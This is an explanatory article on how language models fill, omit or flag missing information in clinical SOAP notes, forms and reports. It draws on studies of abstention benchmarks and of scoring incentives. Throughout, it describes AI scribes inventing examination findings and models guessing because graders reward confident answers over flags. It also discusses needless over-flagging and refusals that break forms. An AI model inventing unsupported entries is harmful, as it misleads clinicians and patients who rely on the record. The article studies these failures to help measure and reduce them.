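# How language models handle missing information in reports, forms and clinical notes

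## What it means for a document to expect information the model was not given

People now use large language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting what comes next, to fill in forms and database records and to draft documents that follow a set pattern, such as clinical notes, consultants' reports and court filings. Readers of these documents expect particular information in particular places: a source for a figure in a report, a rating in a form, an examination in a clinical note. When the model hasn't been given that information, it may invent it, leave it out, mark it as missing or ask for it. Readers often can't tell an invented entry from a real one.

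The problem is easy to see in clinical notes because their layout is regular. Many follow the SOAP format, which StatPearls (2024), an online medical reference, divides into four headings. Subjective covers what the patient reports. Objective covers what clinicians measured or observed, including vital signs, examination findings and laboratory results. Assessment gives the diagnosis or possible diagnoses, and Plan gives the next steps.

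### A telephone consultation

Suppose a woman phones her doctor about a cough that began three days ago. She says her throat looks red in the mirror, her thermometer showed 37.9 °C and she is not short of breath. The doctor advises rest and asks her to call back if she gets worse. An AI scribe, software that drafts clinical notes from the audio or transcript of a consultation, must then write a SOAP note.

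Nobody examined the patient during the call. *Telephone consultations* (van Galen and Car, 2018) lists the inability to examine patients as a key disadvantage of such calls, which make up as many as a quarter of patient-physician interactions in settings such as UK primary care. The scribe can handle the Objective part of the note in at least six ways.

| Response | What the Objective part then contains |
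|---|---|
| Invent a normal examination | "Temp 36.8 °C. Throat normal. Lungs clear to auscultation." |
| Move the patient's own report | "Temp 37.9 °C. Throat red. Not short of breath." |
| Omit the part | Nothing; the note runs from Subjective straight to Assessment |
| Mark it as missing | "Not examined (telephone consultation)." |
| Ask the clinician | Nothing yet; the scribe asks whether an examination took place at some other time |
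| Refuse the task | There is no note; the scribe replies that it cannot write one without findings |

Moving the patient's report into the examination section is wrong, but easy to overlook because every detail comes from the call. StatPearls lists "stomach pain" under Subjective, as a symptom, and "abdominal tenderness to palpation" under Objective, as a sign that an examiner found. The two are easy to confuse on a call, since van Galen and Car advise doctors to ask patients to describe their breathing, vital signs and rashes, as a kind of indirect examination. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial scribes, and two made this mistake, writing examination findings into notes of telephone calls.

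An empty section leaves the reader to guess whether the doctor did not examine the patient or the software lost the findings. MDDUS, a UK medical defence organisation, advises doctors to document telephone consultations more fully, to make up for the missing examination. HL7's *ValueSet data-absent-reason*, part of a standard for exchanging medical records, lists 15 codes, most of them reasons why expected content is missing. "Not performed" fits the examination missing from a telephone consultation. "Not asked" would fit a question about allergies that never came up, and "asked but unknown" one that the patient could not answer. Choosing a code also requires evidence, because a scribe that enters "asked but unknown" when nobody asked has made something up.

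Asking works if the clinician is available and knows the answer. Refusing is honest, but it leaves out three parts of the note that the call supports, and it can break software that expects the result. For that reason, *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026), an experiment on form-filling, counts refusals that break the form separately from fabrications. It also describes a refusal that software can read, in which one model returned a short record with the status "insufficient data" and a reason.

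### The basic terms

A *gap* is a piece of information that the document type calls for and the input does not contain. The input is everything the model received: the transcript, any attached record and the instructions. A blank can therefore be a gap for the scribe but not for the doctor, who may have seen the patient that morning. *Fabrication*, which many authors call "hallucination" or "confabulation", means stating specific content for a gap as if the input supported it. The term implies nothing about intent. *Flagging* means showing that the information is missing, with a marker, a placeholder or a sentence.

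In forms and databases, the missing information often belongs in a *required field*, which the model must fill for the output to be valid. Some forms allow an *escape value*, such as "insufficient evidence" or null, that lets the model fill the field truthfully.

*Answerability* is whether an input contains enough information to answer a question. *Abstention* is when a model declines to answer because it lacks the grounds. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of research on abstention, defines abstention more broadly to include refusals on ethical grounds. It uses a function $a(x)$, from 0 to 1, for how far an input $x$ can be answered, and a function $r(x, y)$ for how far a response $y$ abstains, from 0 for a full answer to 1 for full abstention. If $a(x) = 0$, then $r$ should be 1, however confident the model is. For the woman with the cough, a model might make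 a good estimate that there is a 95% chance her lungs sound clear, but it should still abstain because the call contains no information about what the doctor heard. A scribe that writes "not examined" and completes the other three parts abstains on only one field, which is usually what a document needs.

An *underspecified request* leaves open a choice or a value that the model needs in order to carry it out. For example, a doctor might say "write a letter about this call" without naming the recipient, and a specialist would need a very different letter from an employer. The doctor can easily name the recipient if asked. But if the document calls for findings from an examination that never took place, asking can only confirm that there are none.

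### Misreading, ignorance and missing inputs

A model can also misreport information it has, as when a patient says three days and the scribe writes three weeks. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a summary in which the US drug regulator rejects an Ebola vaccine, although the source article reports an approval. Errors of general knowledge are a separate problem. A scribe that adds a wrong maximum dose for paracetamol has a false belief about medicine, or something that works like one, and a fuller transcript would not necessarily have corrected it.

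Researchers have not settled on terms for these differences. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, studied one-sentence machine summaries of BBC articles. They call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it misrepresents material in the source and *extrinsic* if it adds material that the source does not contain. One system described Sadiq Khan, a candidate in the coming London mayoral election, as a former mayor, which is intrinsic. Another gave his rival Zac Goldsmith the first name Nigel, which is extrinsic. Inventing information to fill a gap is also extrinsic, with the added condition that readers expected something there. But *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) uses "extrinsic" for failures of what a model learned in training, so the term's meaning depends on whose definition is being used.

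Sometimes the whole input is missing. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "mirage" for a model's confident description of an image that nobody supplied. The paper distinguishes this from inventing details within a genuine task, because the model has assumed an input that does not exist and bases everything else on it. A model working as a scribe would make the same error if it wrote a complete note after the recording failed to upload.

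### Why a true entry can be a false record

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) uses *faithfulness* to mean agreement with the source and *factuality* to mean agreement with the world. An answer can be factual without being faithful. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief*, a text says Google was founded in 2001 and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. Maynez and colleagues call a true addition a "factual hallucination" and accept it where it improves a summary, as when one system correctly added the year 2016 to its summary of a story about the London election. However, they found that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations in their sample were erroneous, so few would be acceptable on this basis.

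That tolerance seems reasonable for a news summary, but less so for an entry that records an observation, because the entry also asserts that the observation took place. Berdahl, Moran and colleagues (2019) relied on this implication in *Concordance Between Electronic Clinical Documentation and Physicians' Observed Behavior*, which compared emergency physicians' notes with what observers saw and heard. They treated "lungs clear to auscultation" as verifiable because it implies that the physician listened with a stethoscope. They left out "respirations unlabored" because it implies no such act.

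Suppose the woman's lungs really were clear on the day of the call. The invented entry would describe them correctly but still misreport the consultation. A colleague who hears crackles two days later will take them for a change since a normal examination, although nobody had listened to her lungs before. Someone could find the error only by comparing the entry with what happened on the call, because it matches the patient's condition.

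Doctors wrote such entries before language models did. Berdahl and colleagues shadowed nine trainee physicians through 180 encounters, and observers confirmed 760 of the 1,429 body systems (53.2%) that the notes verifiably presented as examined. Unconfirmed entries were more common for body systems less related to the patient's complaint. For patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints, observers could not confirm 27 of 33 ear, nose and throat examinations, compared with 3 of 55 examinations of the abdomen or genitourinary system. Nine trainees from one residency program are a narrow sample, but the result shows that human notes can't be treated as an error-free standard.

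### What a model may legitimately fill in

The input supports much that it does not state word for word. "Postprandial pain" only translates "it hurts after I eat". Fox and colleagues allow a scribe that knows the date of the consultation to turn "yesterday" into a calendar date. Maynez and colleagues likewise do not count anything a reader can infer from the source as hallucination.

Measured error rates depend heavily on how much inference the evaluation allows. In *Beyond Literal Summarization*, Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), who work for the clinical-software vendor Augnito, had a language model judge SOAP notes from 100 consultations under two sets of rules. When the judge had to flag every claim that the transcript did not state explicitly, the mean hallucination rate was 35.2%. When it could accept medical synonyms and reasonable clinical inference, and had reference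 data to help, the rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human annotators found.

Part of that fall is justified, since Zestril and lisinopril are the same drug. But the study's own sample note shows that inference can lead to invented details. It lists "a 15 pack-year history" for a former smoker. A pack-year is one pack a day for a year, and the patient says only that he smoked for about fifteen years, so the figure depends on a daily count that nobody gave. His age, 54, is not in the conversation either, though it could have come from the chart the doctor mentions. Under the looser rules, "in no acute distress" also counts as a standard phrase for a patient with normal vital signs, but the transcript contains no vital signs.

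Whether the rest of a note can support a missing entry depends on the kind of entry. A diagnosis is a conclusion, so symptoms and history can support one the doctor never stated, although the doctor still has to agree with it. Fox and colleagues report that Australia's regulator treats a scribe as a medical device once it generates a diagnosis the clinician did not state. An examination finding reports an event, and symptoms cannot show that the event happened, however well they fit.

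Unsupported content is also acceptable when the reader can see that it is unsupported. A labelled assumption, such as "dose assumes normal kidney function; no result available", shows the doctor what to check. A placeholder like "[examination findings]" in a template marks where the findings belong. A lecturer who wants a sample note for students is asking for invented findings, and these become a problem only if the sample loses its label and ends up in a patient's file.

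### Two error rates

If a test contains nothing but gaps, a model can get a perfect score by flagging everything. A fair test therefore needs inputs without the information and comparable inputs with it. Usman's experiment, for example, includes customer-support tickets whose calls nobody transcribed, and control versions of the tickets with the transcript present. From such a pair come two rates:

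$$\text{fabrication rate} = \frac{\text{documents with invented content for the gap}}{\text{all documents with the data absent}}$$

$$\text{over-flagging rate} = \frac{\text{documents that report the data as missing}}{\text{all documents with the data present}}$$

*Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) defines a similar pair of rates for questions. A model should have a high abstention rate on questions that call for abstention and a low over-abstention rate on answerable ones. In documents, a low fabrication rate does not guarantee a high flagging rate, because a scribe that leaves out the Objective part without saying so neither fabricates nor flags.

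The counts below are invented. They describe four scribes, each tested on 100 telephone calls and on 100 visits that included an examination.

| Scribe | Calls with an invented examination | Visits marked "not examined" |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| B | 10 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| C | 15 of 100 | 3 of 100 |
| D | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 |

Scribe A writes "not examined" in every note, so it never invents an examination and ranks best of the four if only fabrication is counted. B also ranks ahead of C on that measure. But in a practice with 200 calls and 800 visits, B would invent 20 examinations and omit 320 real ones, while C would invent 30 and omit 24. Which is worse depends on the harm each kind of error does, and an invented finding is probably harder for the signing doctor to notice than a missing one. A single accuracy figure would not separate the two kinds of error.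 With 50 calls and 950 visits, scribe D would be right 95% of the time even though it would invent an examination for every call.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why training might lead a model to fill gaps, but it can't be used to determine how often a given product does so. Controlled experiments can establish causes. Usman, for example, keeps the input and the question fixed and changes only the answer format, so a consistent difference in fabrication must come from the format. But inputs built for a test reveal little about how often models fabricate in ordinary work.

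Audits examine what real products wrote, and the error rates they report depend heavily on the reviewer's standard. Fox and colleagues had one model review the same 1,295 suspected errors twice, under different instructions. It upheld 9.3% when told to reject every suspicion it defensibly could, and 79.0% under a lenient standard. Their audit has no doctor-written notes of the same consultations, so it cannot show whether scribes do worse than doctors.

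Incident reports can show that the people responsible for a document missed a fabrication, but not how often this happens, because they don't give the total number of cases. Trials of remedies measure the effect of a change, such as adding an escape value like "unknown" to a form. These trials need to measure both how often the model fabricates missing information and how often it flags information as missing when it was provided. Otherwise, a remedy that made the model flag everything would appear to work.

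## Why training and scoring push models toward complete documents

Developers usually train a language model in two stages. During *pretraining*, the model learns to predict the next word across a very large collection of existing text. During *post-training*, developers adjust it so that human raters or automatic graders score its answers highly. Pretraining can teach a model to fill gaps because most finished documents come from people who had the information that belonged in them. Post-training can reinforce the habit because many graders give a blank no more credit than a wrong entry.

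### Learning from authors who knew more

Suppose a developer trains a scribe on in-person visits for a cough, pairing each transcript with the note the doctor wrote. The doctors listened to every patient's chest but did not say aloud what they heard. The transcript is the input $x$ and the note is the document $y$. What the doctor heard is a fact $z$ that shaped the note but does not appear in the transcript. Because the model receives only $x$, the best it can learn is an average over the possible findings:

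$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(y \mid x, z)\, p(z \mid x)$$

Here $p(z \mid x)$ is how often each finding occurs among patients with similar transcripts, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is how doctors write up that finding. Generating a note from this average is equivalent to drawing a finding at random from $p(z \mid x)$ and then writing what a doctor who had heard it would write. A reader can't tell from the note whether a doctor actually heard the finding.

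Suppose 90% of the training notes say "lungs clear" and the rest describe wheezes or crackles. The scribe then receives 1,000 transcripts of visits where the doctor skipped the examination. These look just like the training transcripts, because the doctors in the training data examined patients in silence. If the scribe samples each wording in proportion to its probability, it writes "lungs clear" about 900 times and reports abnormal sounds about 100 times. If it always picks the most likely wording, it writes "lungs clear" all 1,000 times. It never writes "not examined", because no doctor in the training data did. Training on more notes of the same kind would only make its estimate of the 90% more precise.

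The argument fails if the input shows that information is missing and the training documents record such gaps. "No examination" is then one of the possible values of $z$. A transcript that opens with "thanks for calling back" makes that value very likely, and a model trained on notes that say "not examined (telephone)" would write the same.

To learn when to write "not examined", a model needs both training notes that use the phrase and transcripts that show when it applies. Suppose that 800 of every 1,000 consultations in the training data are visits and 200 are telephone calls. Doctors record a finding for every visit, usually "lungs clear". For calls, they write "not examined" 70% of the time and otherwise leave the section blank. If the transcripts don't show which consultations were calls, a model that samples its wording writes "not examined" in about 140 of 1,000 new notes, but in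 visits and calls alike. Only about 28 of the 200 calls get the phrase, while about 160 get an invented finding. A model that always picks the likeliest wording writes "lungs clear" in every note.

If the transcripts do reveal the calls, what a model learns depends on what doctors wrote about them. It would learn to leave the examination section blank if doctors left it blank, and to enter a normal examination if they let a template supply one. It would probably learn the second habit from some human notes, since observers in Berdahl and colleagues' study could not confirm nearly half of the examinations they checked.

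### When a model believes its own entry

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses mathematically what happens when a model imitates an expert who knew something the model does not. Its smallest example has two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from the expert's choices, but never sees the prize's location, gives each box a probability of 1/2. Choosing with those probabilities is equivalent to imagining a location at random and then doing what the expert would do if the prize were there, much as the scribe writes up an imagined finding.

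The model's next prediction is worse. Once it has picked a box, it predicts with certainty that the box holds the prize, although the true chance is still 1/2. It does this because the opened box held the prize in every training record. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion, since the model treats its own choice as evidence about a fact it never observed.

In a clinical note, the same mistake would spread one invented finding through the document. Before the AI scribe writes "lungs clear", the transcript makes that finding 90% likely. Afterwards, the scribe treats the entry as a doctor's observation, and therefore as certain. It may go on to write "no sign of pneumonia" in the Assessment and leave a chest X-ray out of the Plan. The resulting note is consistent, so the error is harder to notice.

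The proposed correction is to treat the model's own output as an *intervention*, written $do(a)$, which carries no information about the hidden fact $\theta$:

$$P(\theta \mid do(a)) = P(\theta)$$

Ortega and colleagues compared the two approaches in a simulated game with five slot-machine arms. The expert tended to pull the best arm, but the model did not know which arm that was. In one run, a model that treated its past choices as evidence pulled arm 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, even though arm 3 paid out only five times and arm 1 was the best. Models that treated their choices as interventions moved toward arm 1 in all three runs shown.

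To teach this behaviour, an expert who knows the hidden fact has to show what they would have done at each step of the model's own attempt. Ortega and colleagues describe learning it from stored records alone as an open problem, and a collection of old clinical notes provides only stored records. They also expect the delusion to matter little when the input reveals most of the hidden information, as in a transcript that is clearly of a telephone call.

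Even a perfect correction would solve only part of the problem. It would keep the scribe's estimate of clear lungs at 90%, but the scribe could still write "lungs clear". A doctor can write "not examined" instead, but the box game has no equivalent option because the player has to open one of the boxes.

### An older problem in turning tables into text

Researchers encountered this mismatch between inputs and documents before today's large models, in *data-to-text generation*, where a program writes prose from a table. In *Challenges in Data-to-Document Generation*, Wiseman, Shieber and Rush (2017) paired the statistics of about 4,900 professional basketball games with reports by professional writers. One of the systems they trained wrote that the Houston Rockets had won "in front of their home crowd". The phrase was wrong, and nothing in the statistics supported it. Wiseman and colleagues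 suggest the model produced it because it was likely wording.

The writers knew far more about the games than the tables contained. In *Revisiting Challenges in Data-to-Text Generation with Fact Grounding*, Wang (2020) found that about 40% of these reports' content did not correspond to anything in the tables. In 30 reports that Wang examined by hand, the most common additions were about history, such as career highs and recent form, followed by team schedules. Radiology reports have a similar mismatch because radiologists often compare a scan with an earlier one that the model does not receive.

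Wang also tested whether the mismatch causes errors. He removed the unsupported content from the training reports and retrained three existing systems with their other settings unchanged. The share of extracted facts that matched the tables rose by 2.7 percentage points on average, and in one system it rose from 74.8% to 79.9% on the test games. This is direct evidence for the imitation argument, although the effect is modest and the systems were small and trained only for this task. The measure probably misses part of the benefit because it counts only statements that correspond to a type of entry in the table, so an invented detail about the home crowd would not affect it.

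Mismatched documents also distort scoring. Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues (2019), in *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation*, studied a dataset that pairs tables about people with short biographies, and found that 62% of the biographies contained information missing from the tables. One table described Michael Dahlquist as a drummer but did not name his band, while the human-written biography said he played in Silkworm. Dhingra and colleagues scored two made-up answers against that biography:

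| Answer | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drummer in "the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| Drummer, with no band named | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

BLEU and ROUGE measure how many words and phrases an answer shares with the human text. BLEU scored the answer with the invented band higher because the words around the band, such as "in the", matched the human text. ROUGE scored the answer without a band slightly higher. Dhingra and colleagues' measure, PARENT, also checks answers against the table, and it separated the two more clearly.

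### When a guess scores better than a blank

Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a right entry, 0 for a blank and $-c$ for a wrong entry. If an entry has probability $p$ of being right, filling it in earns $p - c(1-p)$ on average. That is better than leaving it blank when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

| Penalty for a wrong entry | Filling pays if the chance of being right exceeds |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
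| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

If wrong answers carry no penalty, any guess that might be right scores better on average than a blank, even a birthday guessed at random. In the earlier example, the scribe's "lungs clear" has a 90% chance of matching the patient's condition, so the penalty for a wrong entry would have to exceed 9 points for a blank to score better on average.

If the grader accepts only what the transcript supports, a guess that fills a gap has no chance of being right, and even a small penalty makes guessing a losing strategy. Credit for flagging the gap also discourages guessing. If a correct "not examined" earns $b$ points, a guess scores higher on average only when $p > (b+c)/(1+c)$, where $p$ is the chance that the guess is right and $c$ is the penalty for a wrong one. At $b = 1$, a guess can never do better than the flag.

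In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech argue that the main tests of language models don't penalize wrong answers. Of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed, nine grade each answer as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a 10-point scale, but its rubric suggests that an admission of ignorance could score lower than a "fair" answer containing a hallucination.

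The paper proves that when answers are graded only as right or wrong, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the model believes about the answer. A model that always guesses therefore outscores an otherwise identical model that admits uncertainty, which gives developers who want a higher leaderboard rank a reason to prefer the model that guesses. Letting a model search for information does not remove this incentive, because guessing still improves the expected score when the search fails.

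Kalai and colleagues propose that established benchmarks state a confidence threshold $t$ in their instructions and deduct $t/(1-t)$ points for each error. This is the rule above, with the penalty set to produce the desired threshold. A threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3, although the paper gives 2. They would rather change the main benchmarks than add special hallucination tests, because they expect the many existing right-or-wrong scores to outweigh such tests.

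#### What the theory of pretraining covers

The paper also argues that pretraining causes errors even if the training text contains none. It compares generating a valid statement with the simpler task of judging whether a given statement is valid. A pretrained model's error rate when generating statements is roughly at least twice its error rate when judging them, provided that plausible errors greatly outnumber valid answers and the model is well calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match actual frequencies. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper derives a lower limit on the error rate from the share of facts that appear only once in the training text. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once, the model should get at least about 20% wrong.

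This result mainly explains ignorance of facts that a model could have learned, such as a birthday that might have appeared more often in the training text. It applies less directly to the findings from tomorrow's consultation, which could not have appeared there at all. Still, the theory allows for training text in which authors say "I don't know", and its count of facts that appear once excludes those statements. That fits the imitation argument, in which a model can learn to record an absence from authors who did so.

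An earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, could not represent gaps. As *Innovation* (2026) explains, that version covers only text generated without a prompt and treats a statement as a fact if it belongs to the range of documents the training text came from. The 2025 paper adds prompts but acknowledges that its definition of an error still excludes "hidden context" outside the prompt and response. Whether a patient's lungs were actually clear is hidden context, but the transcript is part of the prompt, so a grader could apply the theory to gaps by counting every finding the transcript doesn't support as an error.

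#### Objections to the scoring argument

*Nature* published a version of the paper in May 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. One objection to its argument is that a model that often abstains would not be useful. InfoQ (2025) reported that OpenAI's researchers had cut the error rate from 75% in o4-mini to 26% in GPT-5-thinking-mini. It also quoted a commenter on the forum Hacker News, who pointed out that more than half of the responses would then be "I don't know" and wrote that "Nobody would use something that did that". This is a serious problem for a chatbot that answers one question at a time, but less so for a clinical note, where a scribe can abstain on a single entry.

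A more important weakness is that the 2025 paper includes no experiment that changes the scoring and measures the effect. It shows only what a score-maximising model would do. Developers do not have to train on the scores they publish, and the paper cites post-training methods that have reduced hallucinations. Most of the ten benchmarks consist of exam questions, mathematics problems and coding tasks that have answers. They could teach a general habit of guessing, but they don't test what a model does when a document calls for information that nobody supplied.

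Scoring during post-training could also reward a model for adding detail to a guess. Developers often use a *reward model*, a program that scores answers in place of human raters. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that if this program gives more weight to length and confidence than to accuracy, training will push a model toward detailed fabrications. A scribe trained this way might add a heart rate and breathing rate to the invented chest examination, because a fuller note would score better.

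### Rubrics that deduct for missing content

Graders of long documents often use a rubric, a list of what the document should contain. *OpenSkillEval* (Ying, Ai and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on 677 tasks, including writing reports from tables of data. A language model scores each report's completeness from 1 to 5. A report gets 5 if it addresses every requirement, 4 if it lacks one or two minor details and 3 if it has notable gaps. If the task asks for a figure broken down by genre and year, the report must include both breakdowns.

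The rubric makes no exception for data that do not exist. The completeness judge receives the requirements and the report's text, but not the data, so it cannot check whether an omission was justified. A report could lose a point for leaving out the breakdown by year, even if the table has no dates.

Ying and colleagues score accuracy separately. An AI agent runs code to compare the report's figures with the data, and another check covers the report's claims. They also use a language model to filter out tasks that are underspecified or only weakly supported by the source material, so their benchmark should contain few tasks with information that is truly missing. The risk is greater if someone applies the same rubric to ordinary work or uses it as a training reward.

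Even with the accuracy checks, a report could score higher by inventing a figure than by leaving it out. Suppose a task requires the customers' average age, but the data contain no ages. Leaving it out reduces completeness from 5 to 4. Inventing it keeps completeness at 5 but makes one of the report's 20 figures wrong. *OpenSkillEval* converts a pass rate $r$ to its five-point scale as $4r + 1$, so a pass rate of 95% becomes 4.8. If both accuracy checks use pass rates and both catch the error, the report loses 0.4 points in total for the invention, compared with 1 point for the omission.

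Other parts of the benchmark have different rules for missing material. In presentations, a blank chart counts as missing content and loses marks. The website task supplies no images, so under its rubric the judge should expect placeholders and not penalise the lack of real pictures. The rubric favours labelled grey boxes over empty black ones. A report rubric could make a similar exception for a sentence such as "the data do not include customers' ages".

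Scoring a model's document against an expert's can create the same incentive without an explicit deduction. *EXPERTLONGBENCH* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to compare model outputs with human-written documents, including clinical notes. One of its measures is the share of checklist items for which the model's document contains the expert's information. If the expert knew an examination finding that was missing from the model's input, a model that wrote "not available" would lose that item, while one that guessed a normal result would often gain it.

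The 11 models in that study produced content for over 67% of the required items, but the best average score was only 26.8% on F1, a measure that combines precision and coverage. The models were much better at covering the expected topics than at getting them right. Training that rewards complete documents would likely produce this gap, but so could misread inputs and poor specialist knowledge.

### Obeying the format or accepting the premise

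Another explanation, which puts less weight on missing facts or guessing, is that developers train models to follow a required format more strictly than they train them to abstain. Usman argues for this after finding that GPT-5.5 invented content in 2% of prose answers but in every answer with required fields. GPT-5.5 could evidently recognise the gap, so ignorance does not explain its result. Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented content in 98% of prose answers too, so required fields cannot be the whole explanation for its result.

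The other explanation is that models accept what a request presupposes. "Write up the chest findings" implies that someone examined the chest, and a cooperative listener normally accepts such implications. A model that has learned to be helpful might do the same even when nothing in the transcript supports them. Usman compares this to sycophancy, in which a model accepts a user's framing against the evidence, except that here the pressure comes from the form.

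These explanations could all be partly true, but each predicts that a different change would reduce fabrication:

| Explanation | Change that should reduce fabrication |
|---|---|
| Imitation | Train on documents whose authors recorded missing information |
| Scoring | Penalise wrong entries during training, or reward correct flags |
| Format obedience | Make the field optional, or ask for prose |
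| Accepted presupposition | Ask whether anyone examined the chest before asking for findings |

Some of these tests need further controls. A model might fill a required field because it is imitating similar records in its training text, which nearly always have that field filled, rather than obeying the format. Researchers could compare a field that is often blank in real records, such as a fax number, with one that is rarely blank, such as a date of birth. If both are required and both are missing from the input, a model that imitates should invent more dates of birth than fax numbers, while one that strictly obeys the format should invent both at about the same rate.

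Researchers could separate the effects of imitation and scoring by testing the same model before and after post-training. If imitation is responsible, the pretrained model should already fill gaps, with normal and abnormal findings in roughly the proportions found in real notes. If scoring is responsible, fabrication should increase during post-training when wrong entries carry no penalty, and the invented findings should shift toward the most likely answer. In the earlier example, "lungs clear" entries would rise from about 900 in 1,000 toward all 1,000. Post-training can change many behaviors at once, so a stronger test would train two copies of the same pretrained model on identical tasks and penalize unsupported entries in only one.

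## Tests of whether models recognise that a question cannot be answered

To flag missing information, a model has to detect the gap and report it instead of supplying an answer. Researchers have mostly studied this with questions rather than documents, because questions are easier to score. They take a question that the input answers, remove the fact needed to answer it, and give a model both versions. The model should answer the original and abstain on the altered version.

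Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, define the altered copy formally. Let $P$ be the facts in a problem, $Q$ the question, and $F(P, Q)$ the set of answers that follow logically. Removing the fact $P_i$ makes a missing-premise problem if

$$|F(P, Q)| = 1 \quad \text{and} \quad |F(P \setminus \{P_i\}, Q)| \neq 1$$

In one source problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 540 metres. Without the sprint length, the total cannot be calculated.

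Tests of this kind go back to SQuAD 2.0, a reading test that Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang (2018) introduced in *Know What You Don't Know*. They left the paragraphs intact and paid people to write 53,775 questions that the paragraphs did not answer, each with a tempting wrong answer in the text. For example, one question asks for the name of a 1937 whaling treaty. The paragraph mentions the treaty without naming it, but does name the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940. Systems got full marks on an unanswerable question if they abstained, and none if they gave any answer. The best system scored 66.3 out of 100 across answerable and unanswerable questions, compared with 89.5 for people and 48.9 for a program that always abstained.

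### Maths problems with a premise removed

Fan and colleagues removed one fact from each of 582 school-level word problems and 58 competition problems, and checked by hand that the altered problems were unsolvable. GPT-4o judged whether each model's response identified the missing fact and either declined to answer or asked for it. The table shows how often six of the models abstained.

| Model | School problems, fact missing | School problems, complete | Competition problems, fact missing |
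|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.7% | 0.3% | 30.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 54.5% | 0.5% | 5.8% |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 0.5% | 15.4% |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 1.4% | 11.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 0.2% | 15.4% |

Nearly all the errors on school problems were failures to abstain. The models answered or kept working on many problems that had no solution, but they rarely abstained on a complete one.

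GPT-4o abstained far more often when the gap was obvious. In another set, Fan and colleagues attached questions to the wrong problems, such as a question about pencils at the end of a story about cookies. GPT-4o abstained on 96.3% of these, but on only 46.9% of school problems that lacked one number and 15.4% of competition problems that lacked one of several conditions. A consultation transcript is probably closer to the harder problems, because it contains most of what the note needs.

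Four of the six models in the table are *reasoning models*, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. Three of them had the lowest abstention rates on the school problems, but o1 had the highest, so long working does not always prevent a model from recognising that information is missing. Long working did not help DeepSeek-R1 recognise this, though it wrote an average of 3,246 tokens (words or pieces of words) on the altered school problems, compared with 1,226 on the complete ones.

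### AbstentionBench

A fairer test of reasoning compares each reasoning model with the model its developers started from. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) did this in *AbstentionBench*, which combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. They compared DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen 2.5 32B. The reasoning versions abstained 24% less on average, even though s1.1 answered more of the answerable questions correctly than Qwen did.

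Raising s1.1's reasoning budget from 512 to 4,096 tokens also improved its accuracy, but it abstained about as often as before on one set of altered maths problems and less often on another. Results for o1 were mixed. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning rewards models for definite answers, which would fit the scoring argument above.

The benchmark covers six kinds of question, including those with false premises and those whose answers nobody knows. Its "underspecified context" questions, where the source material lacks a needed detail, are the most similar to gaps in documents. For example, an owner might ask how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight.

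The 20 models' abstention rates ranged from near-perfect on questions about unknowable things, such as future events, to almost zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions from which the researchers had deleted everything about the patient. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 32B had the best averages. Size made almost no difference among Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Another language model did the scoring and agreed with human labels 88% of the time. It could count a caveat or a partial answer as abstention, so strict marking probably doesn't explain the MediQ result. However, some of the MediQ questions may still have been answerable. Kirichenko and colleagues dropped a different dataset after finding that models could answer many of its questions without the accompanying text. Medical questions that depend mostly on general knowledge could have the same problem.

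### Partial, irrelevant and missing documents

Many products search for relevant documents and pass them to the model along with the user's question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The search may find only part of the information needed to answer the question. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call the documents sufficient if they contain all the information needed for a definite answer. If someone asks which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient.

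Supplying documents made models abstain less:

| Model | Abstained without documents | Abstained with documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 100% | 18.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.1% | 52% |
| GPT-4o | 34.4% | 31.2% |

Some of this fall is desirable, because the documents did answer many of the questions. However, all the models also gave wrong answers in many cases where the documents were insufficient. Joren and colleagues suggest that seeing any related material may make a model more confident.

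The models also correctly answered 35–62% of the questions whose documents lacked the information needed to answer them. Some were yes-or-no questions that a guess could get right, and others had answers the models had learned in training. In a clinical note, such answers would be fabrications even when correct.

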